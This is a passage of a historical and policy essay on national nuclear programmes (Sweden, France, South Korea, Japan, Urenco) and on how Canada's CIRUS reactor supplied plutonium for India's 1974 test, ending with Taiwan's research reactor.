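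By then the United States had offered a cheaper alternative. At the end of the 1950s it cut the price of enriched uranium, which made light-water reactors much cheaper to fuel. Jonter explains that the price cut also helped stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because light-water reactors are a poorer source of weapons material and every buyer had to promise not to use American uranium for weapons. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Sverige, USA och kärnenergin* also finds that Washington shaped its nuclear aid to keep Sweden from acquiring a weapons capability.

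The offer separated Sweden's plans for nuclear power from its weapons option. While heavy-water reactors were the only practical way to generate nuclear power, the weapons option cost little extra, because the country needed the reactors anyway. Once light-water reactors were cheaper, anyone who wanted to keep heavy water had to justify the extra cost on military grounds, and the government had spent years avoiding a decision on whether it wanted the bomb.

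Prime Minister Tage Erlander had good reasons for avoiding it. His Social Democrats were divided, with the party's women's federation leading the opposition. In 1956 he persuaded the party to wait until 1958, and a party committee then recommended waiting until at least the mid-1960s. FOA went on studying weapon designs under the label of "protection research". Public support fell from 40% in 1957 to 17% in 1965. The army and navy feared that the air force would take most of the nuclear money, and the air force feared for its new fighter. Sweden had also come to rely on American missile technology, which gave Washington another source of leverage over it, and Swedish officers increasingly believed that the United States would protect them in a war.

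Jonter thinks Sweden would probably not have reversed course without Erlander's skill. That may be right about the politics, but the choice of reactor also explains much of the reversal. When Sweden signed the NPT on 19 August 1968, it still lacked a reprocessing plant and a secure supply of heavy water, and its switch to light-water reactors gave it no commercial reason to acquire either.

The spending had some lasting benefit. The engineering company Asea did most of the construction at Marviken and, according to *Ågesta nuclear combined heat and power plant*, a history by the state utility Vattenfall, gained knowledge there that it used in its own light-water reactors. Asea went on to design nine of Sweden's twelve power reactors. Sweden gave up independence in fuel but kept much of it in engineering, nearly the reverse of what an observer in 1955 would have predicted.

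### France and the Westinghouse licence

France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, wanted the country's early reactors to make plutonium for weapons, while the state utility, EDF, wanted them to generate electricity. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium, moderated by graphite and cooled by carbon dioxide could do both, but each purpose called for running it differently. EDF's first reactor, completed in 1962, was geared towards producing plutonium. Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* calculates that it produced only about 40% of the electricity it could have, compared with 60 to 70% for reactors elsewhere.

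From 1965, Westinghouse, the largest American reactor builder, was promoting American light-water designs around the world, and EDF began to look at them. The French graphite reactors became hard to control above about 500 megawatts, so EDF could not cut costs simply by building bigger ones. The CEA defended the national design as a guarantee of independence, and President Charles de Gaulle took its side. De Gaulle resigned in April 1969, and his successor, Georges Pompidou, preferred the American type.

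That October some of the fuel melted in a graphite reactor at Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux, on the Loire. According to a history of the accident by ASN, the French nuclear regulator, EDF had already announced that it was giving up graphite reactors for economic rather than technical reasons.

The French company Framatome held a licence for Westinghouse's pressurised-water reactor, a light-water design. After the 1973 oil shock, the French government decided to expand nuclear power quickly with this technology, and EDF ordered the reactors in long standardised series. EDF connected 58 to the grid between 1977 and 1999. With so many orders, French suppliers learned to make nearly every component. In the early 1980s, Framatome replaced the licence with a cooperation agreement that let it develop and sell its own versions. The last four reactors used a French design, the N4.

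France could take this risk because it was also securing its own supply of enriched uranium. It had built an enrichment plant for its weapons in the 1960s. In 1973 it set up the Eurodif consortium with several other countries, and in 1979 Eurodif opened a much larger commercial plant in southern France. With its own enrichment, France no longer needed natural-uranium reactors to stay independent, whereas Canada, which had no enrichment plant, still did.

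Nuclear power supplied 67% of French electricity in 2024, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in France*. But France has not stayed good at building reactors, even though it owns the design. EDF began building Flamanville 3, the first French unit of the newer EPR design, in 2007, about sixteen years after construction last started on a reactor in France. *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, reports an original budget of €3.3 billion and a schedule of 54 months. The reactor took 17 years to reach the grid and cost €13.2 billion according to EDF, or €23.7 billion according to the national audit court.

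### South Korea's dispute with Westinghouse

South Korea also learned from licensed technology, but it never got free of the licence. In 1987 it began building two reactors at Yeonggwang with technology from the American firm Combustion Engineering, which agreed to teach Korean companies how to design and make them. The Korean firms improved the design, and in December 2009 a group led by Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) won a US$20 billion contract to build four of its APR1400 reactors at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates. Few countries had ever sold a large power reactor abroad. The first three units were connected to the grid between 2020 and 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *US court dismisses Westinghouse case against Korea*.

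By then Westinghouse had acquired Combustion Engineering's reactor business, including the old technology agreements. For Barakah, KEPCO bought about $2 billion of equipment from Westinghouse, including every reactor coolant pump. Korean manufacturers later learned to make the pumps and control systems themselves, and the government began to talk about technological independence.

Export law was the weak point in South Korea's programme. Under guidelines that supplier countries agreed in 1978, South Korea needs American government approval to export a reactor based on American technology. Asia Business Daily's *Provision of Work and Services to Westinghouse for 50 Years* explains that Westinghouse, as the American company concerned, has to file the application. It could therefore block a rival's sale by not filing. In August 2024 remarks reported by the news agency NucNet, Westinghouse said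 that Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), the KEPCO subsidiary that runs the country's reactors, neither owned the underlying technology nor had any right to license it to others.

Winning in court did not help the Koreans much. Westinghouse had sued in 2022, and World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse reaches agreement on IP with Korean companies* reports that an American judge dismissed the case in September 2023 on the grounds that only the US Attorney General could enforce the Atomic Energy Act, but arbitration over the licence continued. In July 2024 the Czech government chose KHNP over Westinghouse as its preferred bidder for new reactors at Dukovany, so the Koreans now had a contract at stake in the dispute.

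Three weeks later, on 7 August, officials from both countries met at the US Department of Energy in Washington. Scientists from the department's Argonne National Laboratory had studied the Korean blueprints and told the meeting that they contained Westinghouse technology. Asia Business Daily's *What Happened on August 7, 2024* reports that KHNP and KEPCO later said they gave in because of this finding. That account is questionable, because the two companies' earlier agreements with Westinghouse and its predecessor, signed in 1997 and after the Barakah sale, included fees but did not bar them from any markets. The Czech deadline probably explains the harsher terms at least as well as the Argonne finding does.

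Westinghouse (2025) announced the settlement on 16 January 2025 without giving its terms, which emerged later that year through the Korean press and parliament. For each reactor they export, the Korean companies must pay Westinghouse a $175 million technology fee and buy $650 million of its goods and services. Together these come to nearly 9% of the price of each reactor at Dukovany. The Czech government also wanted 60% of the work to go to local firms, so Korean companies may be left with about 4 trillion won of a 13 trillion won contract. Westinghouse also gains the right to supply all the fuel for Korean reactors in the Czech Republic and Saudi Arabia, and half the fuel for those elsewhere.

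The agreement also gives Westinghouse the sole right to seek orders in North America, Britain, Japan, Ukraine and the European Union except the Czech Republic, so a Canadian province that wanted a Korean reactor could not simply order one. The terms last for 50 years and renew automatically. They also cover future small reactors, which Westinghouse may examine for its own technology, with an American institution settling any dispute. By August 2025, KHNP had pulled out of bids in Sweden, Slovenia, the Netherlands and Poland, according to NucNet's *South Korea's KHNP Has Withdrawn From Poland Nuclear Projects, Say Reports* (2025). That October, its acting chief executive partly conceded to parliament that the company could not export reactors without Westinghouse's cooperation, according to Asia Business Daily's *KHNP Admits Limits to Independent Exports* (2025).

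He also defended the deal as a way into the American market. That looked less far-fetched a year later, in October 2026, when the two governments outlined a $120 billion plan for eight large reactors in the United States, two of them APR1400s. But World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026) reports that the plan relies on a one-time waiver of the settlement, and that Cameco, a part-owner of Westinghouse, told investors to expect each Korean reactor to bring Westinghouse about $2 billion of value. That is more than twice what the settlement guarantees.

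Korean companies may also buy 5 to 10% of Westinghouse if it lists on the stock market, although Jo (2026), in *Why Korea's industrial giants want a piece of Westinghouse*, stresses that a stake would not guarantee them any contracts. It would also give them little control over the technology. Ko (2026), in *Korea mulls acquiring Westinghouse stake in US investment package*, expects Washington to keep its influence over exports and sensitive technology whoever holds the shares. Japan's Toshiba bought control of Westinghouse in 2006 for $5.4 billion, but one Korean critic says the Americans still kept it away from reactor design. Westinghouse now belongs to two Canadian companies, Brookfield with 51% and Cameco with 49%. The lesson is awkward for Canada, because its investors own the company whose claims bind South Korea, yet American law still governs what that company may sell.

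South Korea can still build and run reactors at home. It has most of what technology sovereignty requires for its own electricity supply, but it isn't free to sell the same technology abroad, and it had hoped to pay for part of the technology with those exports.

### Japan and American consent

By accepting American control over its fuel, Japan obtained facilities that Washington refused to South Korea, which gave up a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s. After some early British help, Japan built its nuclear industry on American light-water reactors. It has almost no uranium, so its planners wanted to stretch imported fuel by reprocessing it and burning the plutonium. But Japan's fuel supply agreement with the United States gave Washington a say over what happened to the fuel after use.

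By 1977 Japan had finished its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, but President Jimmy Carter was trying to discourage plutonium use everywhere. Japanese negotiators argued that a country without energy resources could not abandon a plant it had already built. After months of talks Carter allowed the plant to operate within limits. A new agreement in 1988 replaced these case-by-case approvals with consent in advance for 30 years. The agreement has continued indefinitely since 2018, but either government can end it with six months' notice.

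Japan's nuclear programme has given it nuclear latency, meaning that it has the skills and facilities to build weapons fairly quickly but has not built any. It enriches uranium and owns about 45 tonnes of separated plutonium. Around four-fifths of this is in Britain and France, which reprocessed Japanese fuel under contract. The rest, in Japan, would be enough for about a thousand weapons at the IAEA's figure of eight kilograms each. All of it is under IAEA safeguards.

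Whether Japan intended this is hard to settle. The government has renounced nuclear weapons since 1967, and energy security is enough to explain the programme. But a 1969 foreign ministry planning paper recommended keeping the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons. The economic case for the programme has also weakened. The large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho missed its original completion date of 1997 by more than 25 years, and uranium never became as scarce as Japan's planners had feared.

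American consent limits Japan's latency less than the notice period might suggest. The United States could withdraw its approval for future reprocessing and demand the return of material it had supplied, but Japan would still know how to separate plutonium. The security alliance gives the United States more influence, because a Japanese government that built a bomb would risk losing the American protection that has made a bomb seem unnecessary.

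### Urenco and shared enrichment

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands sought to produce their own enriched uranium, which was the scarce input. In the 1960s the United States supplied nearly all the enriched uranium that Western reactors used, from huge plants that forced uranium gas through porous barriers. All three countries were working on centrifuges, which were expected to enrich uranium with far less electricity, and in the late 1960s they began negotiating a joint venture.

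*Spinning into Europe* (2002), a study of British government files, shows that Prime Minister Harold Wilson's government wanted the partnership not only for commerce but also to help Britain's bid to join the Common Market, the forerunner of the European Union. The government limited the partnership to the Dutch and the West Germans partly to weaken France's leading position in Europe.

The United States nearly blocked Britain's centrifuge design. British and American engineers had traded centrifuge data since the early 1960s, and American officials suspected that the design contained American secrets. Wellerstein (2012), in *More on Centrifuge History*, describes how they threatened to end all nuclear exchanges with Britain unless they could inspect it. The British thought their machine was home-grown and better, and feared that an American claim on any part of it would ruin their chance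 of breaking the American monopoly. Krige (2012), whose research Wellerstein draws on, argues in *Hybrid knowledge* that after years of collaboration nobody could say clearly which country had contributed what. The Americans eventually let the design through. South Korea got the opposite answer 55 years later, when an American laboratory again examined an ally's blueprints for American ideas.

The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970. The UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971) reproduces the text, which gives each country the right to an equal share in the joint companies. A Joint Committee oversees the companies. Each government has one representative and one vote on it, and the chair rotates every year. The committee approves the location of major plants, any change in the companies' ownership, and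 all exports of equipment, materials or know-how outside the three countries, and its directives bind the companies. All its decisions must be unanimous, so any government can block an export it considers dangerous.

A government could also use its veto against a partner, and the drafters addressed this in the rules on supply. The companies had to do their best to fill every enrichment order from customers in the three countries. If they lacked the capacity and the other partners would not pay to expand it, the customer's country could provide the missing money, and the companies then had to fill the order. In return, each government gave up the right to exploit centrifuges commercially on its own. It could not begin a new commercial research programme without first offering it to the joint companies, which had four months to accept. A partner could leave after ten years by giving one year's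 notice.

The work was at first spread less evenly than the shares. All three countries contributed pilot plants and research, but the first production plants were at Almelo in the Netherlands and Capenhurst in England, according to an early account held by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch nuclear archive. West Germany got its own plant, at Gronau, only in 1985. The delay may have been convenient, given how nervous its neighbours were about German enrichment. The treaty forbids the companies to make weapons-grade uranium for weapons and bars all three governments from helping any state without nuclear weapons to acquire them. Even so, A.Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s.

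Urenco is still owned in the original thirds. According to its *Governance*, the British and Dutch governments hold one each, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, share the last. The Joint Committee supervises exports and secrecy but not daily management. When Urenco wanted to build a plant in the United States, the American government signed a treaty in 1992 accepting the Almelo conditions on its own soil. France accepted them in 2005 in order to buy into Urenco's centrifuge-making business. By sharing control, each founder gave up the freedom to act alone but gained a technology that the United States and France both later wanted.

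| Programme | Scarce input | Route taken | Dependence left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (weapons) | American weapon designs | Own bomb in 1952, then the 1958 agreement | American missiles | Lasting access to American designs |
| Sweden | Enriched uranium | Heavy water, then light water from the mid-1960s | Foreign enrichment | No bomb, but its own light-water reactors |
| France | Enriched uranium | Graphite until 1969, then an American licence and its own enrichment | Little on the United States | 67% of electricity from nuclear power in 2024 |
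| South Korea | Reactor designs | Technology transfer from 1987 | Westinghouse and US export approval | Exports, with fees and barred markets |
| Japan | Domestic fuel | Imported reactors, with enrichment and reprocessing at home | American consent and protection | Latency without a weapon |
| Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands (Urenco) | Enriched uranium | Pooled centrifuges from 1970 | Each other's consent | A supplier outside American control |

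## How did a Canadian research reactor supply India's first nuclear test?

India also based its nuclear programme on natural uranium and heavy water, but it began with CIRUS, a reactor at Trombay, near Mumbai, that Canada gave it as foreign aid. India separated plutonium from the reactor's used fuel and used some of it in a nuclear test under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974. Canada ended nuclear trade with India over the test and did not agree to sell it uranium again for almost forty years. By then India had built a fleet of power reactors from a Canadian design without Canadian help.

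### The 1956 agreement

Canada gave India the reactor under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth scheme for aid to Asia. Nik Cavell, the plan's Canadian administrator, suggested a copy of NRX, the research reactor at Chalk River. Khazaeli writes that Cavell expected atomic energy to appeal to Canadians who disliked spending money abroad. India at first declined. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's Atomic Energy Commission, wanted the more advanced NRU, which Canada had not finished, and suggested that India look for a better offer in London or Washington. W.B. Lewis of Chalk River, who had studied with Bhabha at Cambridge, thought NRU too demanding for new operators, and Canada had agreed with Britain and the United States to keep much of its design secret. India settled for NRX in the summer of 1955.

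Canada and India signed the reactor agreement on 28 April 1956. Canada would design and manufacture the reactor, supervise its installation, train the staff and pay the foreign costs, which it estimated at $14 million. India would provide the site, local labour and materials. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), a summary of the agreement, either country could supply the fuel, and the two governments left the details to be settled when the reactor was nearly ready. Canada provided half of the first load. The United States supplied 21 tons of heavy water, and the reactor's name stands for Canada-India-Reactor-United States.

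India promised both suppliers, Canada and the United States, that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. Khazaeli places the promise to Canada in a secret annex, while *CIRUS Reactor* places it in the agreement itself. Nobody defined "peaceful", and neither supplier obtained the right to send inspectors.

Inspections were missing partly because of timing. When Canada made its offer, the IAEA did not exist and few officials expected such an agency soon. Its prospects improved during 1955, but arms control talks stalled that December and the Canadian cabinet went ahead without waiting for common rules. Canada hoped India would accept safeguards voluntarily, although Indian delegates were already opposing them in international meetings. AECL argued that India would otherwise get a reactor from someone else.

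Canada tried to add some controls in 1960, when it settled the fuel supply. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) describes a confidential letter that Harry Williamson, a Canadian diplomat, showed to an American official. Under the letter's terms, Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements, and India would keep its own records and count the fuel once a year. Canada could request a joint audit, but they would have to write the report together, and it would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel. According to the letter, that amount was impossible to measure because the reactor would hold both Canadian and Indian fuel. India could instead offer Canada an equivalent amount of plutonium at a fair market price.

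The American replied that he thought the letter meant "the Canadians had no safeguards". Williamson privately disliked the terms too. He explained that AECL's president, Lorne Gray, had negotiated them with Bhabha before Canada's foreign ministry, the Department of External Affairs, knew. Three days later he gave another reason for the terms, saying that without a deal India might have finished the reactor alone, filled it entirely with Indian fuel and had it fail, which would have damaged Canada's prestige. By 1960 Canada had almost nothing left to bargain with, because it had already promised the reactor and nearly finished building it.

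### How much plutonium CIRUS could make

A reactor's plutonium output depends mainly on how much heat it produces. To produce one megawatt of heat for a day, it has to split roughly one gram of uranium-235. In a reactor like CIRUS, uranium-238 captures enough of the spare neutrons to form about 0.9 grams of plutonium in the same time. CIRUS had a thermal power of 40 megawatts. If it ran at a load factor of 70%, meaning that it produced 70% of the heat it could have produced at full power all year, its annual output would be:

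40 megawatts × 365 days × 0.70 × 0.9 grams per megawatt-day ≈ 9,200 grams

At that rate, CIRUS would take about ten and a half months to produce eight kilograms, the amount inspectors assume is needed for a first bomb and the IAEA calls a "significant quantity". At a load factor of 61%, it would have taken a year.

Published estimates fit this calculation. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* reports that Canadian experts told American diplomats India could produce up to 12 kilograms a year, which would require a load factor of about 91%. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn gives a range starting at 6.6 kilograms, which would require 50%. In a 1974 cable to the State Department, the American embassy in Ottawa reported a Canadian official's estimate, made after the test, that India had 50 to 100 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium from CIRUS. The official privately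 thought the true figure was near or above the top of that range. Producing 50 to 100 kilograms over nearly fourteen years would require an average load factor of only 28 to 55%, so India could have accumulated six to twelve significant quantities even if the reactor often stood idle.

The plutonium was also suitable for weapons. If fuel stays in a reactor for long, some of its plutonium-239 captures another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which makes a bomb harder to design. Operators who want weapons-grade material therefore remove the fuel early. IBTimes UK describes an American report from 1964 that noted fuel changes at CIRUS as often as every six months and concluded that India could begin developing weapons if it chose to. But the frequent changes were weak evidence of intent, because, as Khazaeli points out, reactors burning natural uranium metal have to replace their fuel early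 anyway. An operator with no interest in weapons would have made much the same plutonium.

### The Rajasthan reactors

Before CIRUS was finished, India also asked Canada for a power reactor. Canada wanted stricter terms this time but feared that competitors would offer looser ones. A diplomatic telegram catalogued as *Page 132 from FCO 371_149472* (2023) describes a memorandum in which Canada asked France not to undermine the safeguards that Canada, Britain and the United States all intended to require for Indian power stations. Canadian negotiators also decided to leave safeguards until later, hoping to commit India to a Canadian design first.

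The agreement of 16 December 1963 covered the first reactor of the Rajasthan Atomic Power Station. It gave Canadian inspectors access and included a reciprocal peaceful-purposes clause. According to the IAEA's later safeguards agreement for the station, both governments had promised peaceful use of the fissionable material from Rajasthan and from Douglas Point, its Canadian counterpart.

India soon asked for a second unit, and this time Canada insisted on IAEA inspectors. India refused and threatened to buy from France. After Bhabha died in a plane crash in 1966, AECL brokered a compromise that allowed the inspectors, and the governments signed it that December.

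Canada did not use either sale to bring CIRUS under inspection. Some officials wanted to, and one later recalled that they had known CIRUS was "naked". But the nuclear industry and its allies in the trade department blocked renegotiation, again by arguing that India could buy elsewhere. Canada had far more leverage in 1963 and 1966 than in 1960, because India wanted something Canada had not yet delivered. The 1966 compromise suggests that pressure could work, although India might well have given up the reactors rather than open CIRUS to inspection.

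### The warnings

In February 1966 an American satellite photographed Trombay, where India now had a reprocessing plant as well as CIRUS. India had a civilian reason to separate plutonium. It had little uranium but a great deal of thorium, which is not fissile, and Bhabha planned to use plutonium in reactors that would eventually make thorium usable as fuel. The plant could also supply plutonium for a bomb, and Canadian inspectors had no right to enter it because India had built it without Canada.

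India also refused to sign the NPT. In a note held by the National Security Archive, Canada urged India to accept the draft treaty but conceded that the two countries' security concerns might differ. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. India asked the nuclear powers for a guarantee against Chinese nuclear attack, arguing that this might make an Indian bomb unnecessary, but no guarantee satisfied it. Indian negotiators also saw safeguards as a way for countries with nuclear technology to keep others from acquiring it.

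Canadian experts were uneasy by June 1968, when they told American diplomats that some fuel had been in the reactor so briefly that its plutonium was weapons-grade. Around the autumn of 1970, India stopped reporting how much plutonium it produced. That October, the United States warned India that it would not consider any nuclear explosion a peaceful use.

In October 1971, Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned Indira Gandhi, his Indian counterpart, against using plutonium from CIRUS or Rajasthan in an explosive. Doing so "would inevitably call on our part for a reassessment of our nuclear cooperation", he wrote, according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, an anti-nuclear group. Gandhi dismissed the concern as hypothetical, and Trudeau had no way to check what India was doing with the plutonium.

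Even well-informed Canadians disagreed about how soon India could test. After a visit to India, Gray told American diplomats in early 1972 that there was "no chance" of a test while Gandhi and the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, Homi Sethna, remained in office. He thought preparations would take three or four years, while staff at the Atomic Energy Control Board, Canada's nuclear regulator, expected them to take no more than one. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) cites the historian George Perkovich's view that India began making the main components that spring and that Gandhi approved final preparations in September. An American intelligence estimate in August put the odds that India had decided to test at "roughly even". Five months before the explosion, the American embassy in New Delhi thought an early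 test was less likely than in previous years.

The Canadian government later said the test had surprised it. Khazaeli doubts this because of Trudeau's warning, but the warning only shows that Ottawa thought a test was possible. In March 1972 Canadian officials had told the Americans that they had no evidence India had decided to go ahead, and that it could not do so without giving some sign of its intentions.

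### The "peaceful nuclear explosion"

India detonated an implosion device more than 100 metres underground at eight in the morning on 18 May 1974. Two hours later, its foreign secretary told the senior American diplomat in New Delhi that India had carried out a "peaceful nuclear explosion", according to the State Department's *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*. India admitted that the plutonium came from CIRUS but denied breaking any agreement.

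India's claim had some basis in the documents. The pledges of 1956 did not mention explosives, and the United States and the Soviet Union had themselves experimented with nuclear explosions for excavation and mining. According to a French diplomatic note in the University of Maryland Digital Archive, the unpublished terms of 1960 also probably left India free to use its own uranium in the reactor. But India had known for years how its suppliers understood the word "peaceful". In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable written on the day of the test, Schneider (1974) pointed out that the American warning of 1970 specifically ruled out explosives made with CIRUS plutonium. India had never accepted that interpretation. He also found no deception in Indian officials' public statements, since they had acknowledged studying such explosions.

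Few people believed the test had a civilian purpose. Jurgensen (1974), the French ambassador, reported that hardly anyone did even in India. When Canada's foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, relayed the Indian explanation to the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, he called it "total nonsense". Kissinger also admitted that American safeguards on the heavy water had been "lousy", according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Indian Nuclear Explosion'* (1974).

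Canadian ministers later stressed that India had not used CANDU technology for the bomb, as one told Parliament in a debate recorded by openparliament.ca. That appears to be true of the device India tested. Canadian inspectors nevertheless suspected that the CANDU reactor at Rajasthan had added to India's stock of weapons-grade plutonium, because they knew of "several" fuel bundles that had left it after very little use. Those bundles alone would have added little. A 20-kilogram bundle used that briefly contains at most about 11 grams of plutonium, so India would have needed more than 700 for a significant quantity. A more serious problem, described in the American cable that reported the suspicion, was that a CANDU can be refuelled at full power, which makes it hard for inspectors to confirm how long each bundle has been inside. Some Canadian engineers feared that the world would come to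 see their reactor as a "do-it-yourself bomb kit".

### Why Canada sold

One explanation is the Cold War. The Colombo Plan rested on the idea that economic aid would help poor countries resist communism, and India was the most important neutral country in Asia. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Duane Bratt think India's position between the two blocs encouraged Canada to trade with it. Khazaeli replies that Canada was not trying to strengthen India militarily. Canada refused India's request for sensitive nuclear materials during the 1962 war with China, and sold a reactor to Pakistan, India's main enemy. American officials, by contrast, discussed in 1962 whether it would be desirable for India to "beat Communist China to the punch" with a bomb of its own.

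Her evidence counts against a military motive but barely weakens the idea that Canada used aid to compete with the Soviet Union. Pakistan also belonged to the Colombo Plan, so a donor trying to keep Asian countries out of the Soviet camp had reason to help both India and Pakistan.

Commerce also mattered, although Canada lost money on CIRUS. The reactor eventually cost $24 million, and Canadian officials hoped it would lead to later sales. Khazaeli compares this to a shop selling one item below cost to attract customers. At one point she calls it the most compelling explanation for the gift, which is hard to reconcile with her conclusion that economics was not a key driver. The commercial motive is clearer at Rajasthan, where AECL and the trade department repeatedly resisted safeguards that might lose the order.

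The argument about rival suppliers, which supported the commercial one, was partly right. Britain had helped India build a small research reactor, Apsara, and supplied enriched fuel for it, and the United States was training Indian scientists. But Khazaeli finds that Canada's offer was the most attractive India had received, which suggests that India could not have got the same thing elsewhere on equal terms. By 1960 the American official who read the Canadian fuel letter was saying his government would not accept similar wording. He also feared that such weak terms, if they became known, would encourage other suppliers to relax theirs, adding to the competition that Canada had given as its excuse.

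Khazaeli attributes Canada's decision to supply the reactor mainly to its image of itself as a middle power. After the Second World War, Prime Minister Louis St-Laurent and his foreign minister, Lester Pearson, wanted a foreign policy distinct from Britain's and America's. They got on well with Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, and saw Canada as a bridge between the West and the newly independent countries. Supplying a reactor showed both Canadian skill and generosity. C.D. Howe, the minister responsible for atomic energy, called it "concrete evidence" of Canada's willingness to share with poorer countries. On this view, Canadian leaders gave little thought to an Indian bomb because they did not think about nuclear technology the way military planners would.

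Williamson's remarks in 1960 support her, since he attributed Canada's surrender on safeguards to its fear of losing prestige. Her account also fits Canada's decision in 1965 to restrict its uranium exports to peaceful uses, which it made partly because critics had accused it of a double standard that exempted its old allies. But self-image is a flexible explanation that can account for both the generous terms of 1956 and the strict ones Canada adopted after 1974. It explains the original gift better than the later failure to strengthen the safeguards, because by the mid-1960s the foreign ministry wanted better ones and commercial interests largely prevented it from getting them for CIRUS.

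### What the cut-off achieved

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation immediately after the test but took two years to end it permanently. According to Perkovich, the two governments held secret talks in August 1974 about restoring a reactor at Rajasthan. In February 1975, Gandhi told India's parliament that Canada had cancelled an export permit for nuclear equipment (The Press, *Permit cancelled*, 1975). Officials from both countries then drafted terms for resuming cooperation, but the Canadian cabinet rejected the terms, and Canada ended nuclear cooperation in May 1976.

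CIRUS kept running after the break, until 2010, because India could fuel and operate it alone and Canada had no practical way to take it back. Dawn reports that the reactor, which was never under IAEA safeguards, produced much of the plutonium in India's weapons stockpile.

The cut-off hurt the civilian programme more, even though its reactors were the ones inspectors could visit. The first Rajasthan unit had started in 1972, but India had to complete the second itself, and it did not start until 1980. The Soviet Union supplied some of what Canada had withheld, and the United States went on selling enriched uranium for a separate power station at Tarapur. India also had Canadian blueprints, and engineers who had trained on Canadian reactors. Canada had taught India enough to continue alone, whereas suppliers often deliver a finished plant without teaching the customer how to design one.

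India went on to make the CANDU type its standard reactor. Reevely (2026), in *India wants to buy less Canadian uranium. Canada’s nuclear lab is helping*, reports that 21 of India's 25 power reactors are of this kind and that it is building more. Canada's embargo therefore delayed India by years without keeping it from the technology, and excluded Canadian companies from building most of that fleet.

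### The return of Canadian uranium

India still needed uranium, which eventually led Canada to resume nuclear cooperation. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries formed after the Indian test, exempted India from its usual full-scope safeguards requirement, after India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities and open the civilian ones to the IAEA. Canada signed a cooperation agreement with India in Toronto on 27 June 2010. The preamble, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, refers to the countries' "past cooperation" for peaceful purposes, a description India had defended since 1974.

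The two sides then disagreed over how Canada would monitor its exports. On 6 November 2012 Prime Ministers Stephen Harper and Manmohan Singh announced that negotiators had settled the matter, and the agreement came into force in September 2013. The Government of Canada (2012) presented the agreement mainly as a commercial opportunity. According to the CNSC, Canada's current nuclear regulator, Canadian material may go only to facilities under IAEA safeguards, the same condition Canada sets for other countries.

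Critics objected that Canada was rewarding a country that had built nuclear weapons outside the NPT. Imported uranium could also help the weapons programme by leaving more of India's own uranium for military reactors that inspectors cannot visit. This is possible, but a reactor the size of CIRUS would need only about ten to twenty tonnes a year to make weapons-grade plutonium. India could probably have supplied that from its own mines by generating slightly less electricity.

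The Saskatchewan mining company Cameco began a five-year supply contract with India in 2015. In March 2026, during Mark Carney's visit, it signed a contract to deliver nearly 22 million pounds of uranium concentrate between 2027 and 2035, or roughly 940 tonnes of uranium a year, for about C$2.6 billion at current prices (Cameco 2026). India wants 100 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2047.

Canada is unlikely to regain much leverage from these sales, because India is buying from several countries. Kazakhstan's state uranium company sought its shareholders' approval for a large Indian contract in February 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Cameco and India sign new uranium supply agreement*). In July 2026, Australia signed an arrangement to begin exports to India, which it had delayed for years over fears of weapons use (Graham-McLay, 2026, *Australia agrees to sell uranium to India, ending a long stalemate*).

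In the longer term, India wants to replace imported uranium with its own thorium. Clean Core Thorium Energy, a Chicago company, is developing a thorium fuel for CANDU-type reactors with help from Canada's national nuclear laboratory, which an American consortium runs. A May 2026 briefing for Canada's natural resources minister, which Reevely obtained, acknowledged that the fuel could reduce demand for Canadian uranium. The fuel also contains enriched uranium, which Canada does not produce, so India would have to enrich the uranium itself or find a foreign supplier.

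## Was India an exception, or do civil nuclear exports spread weapons?

Like India, Taiwan, Pakistan, Israel and Iraq used middle powers' civil exports in weapons programmes. They drew on equipment, materials or designs from Canada, France, Norway, Italy or the Netherlands, and Pakistan and Israel built weapons. But more than two dozen other countries have had nuclear power programmes without ever seeking a bomb. Political scientists who have studied the question statistically disagree about whether civil exports make weapons more likely, partly because they count different things as exports.

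### Canada's research reactor in Taiwan

In 1969 Canada sold Taiwan a research reactor based on the same NRX design as CIRUS. It could make about as much plutonium, roughly one bomb's worth a year. Taiwan had begun a weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. By the time the reactor started up in 1973, Canada had recognised the government in Beijing and no longer had diplomatic relations with Taiwan.

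Unlike CIRUS, the Taiwanese reactor was under IAEA safeguards, so inspectors could count the fuel going in and coming out. Taiwan was also assembling the means to reprocess spent fuel, which separates out the plutonium. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) dates French help with reprocessing to 1975. In 1976 the United States, alarmed by its own intelligence and the inspectors' findings, pressed Taiwan to give up reprocessing.

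Taiwan gave way to the United States, partly because it was building power stations that used American enriched uranium. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller cites an account of a 1977 meeting at which most of the Taiwanese officials said they had to accept the American terms. Nuclear power would soon supply half the island's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel.

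Miller dates the end of Taiwan's weapons programme to the late 1970s, but some of the work continued in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States. Taiwan shut down the reactor that year under American pressure. Counting fuel could reveal missing plutonium, but it was less useful for detecting weapons research, which an informant had to expose.

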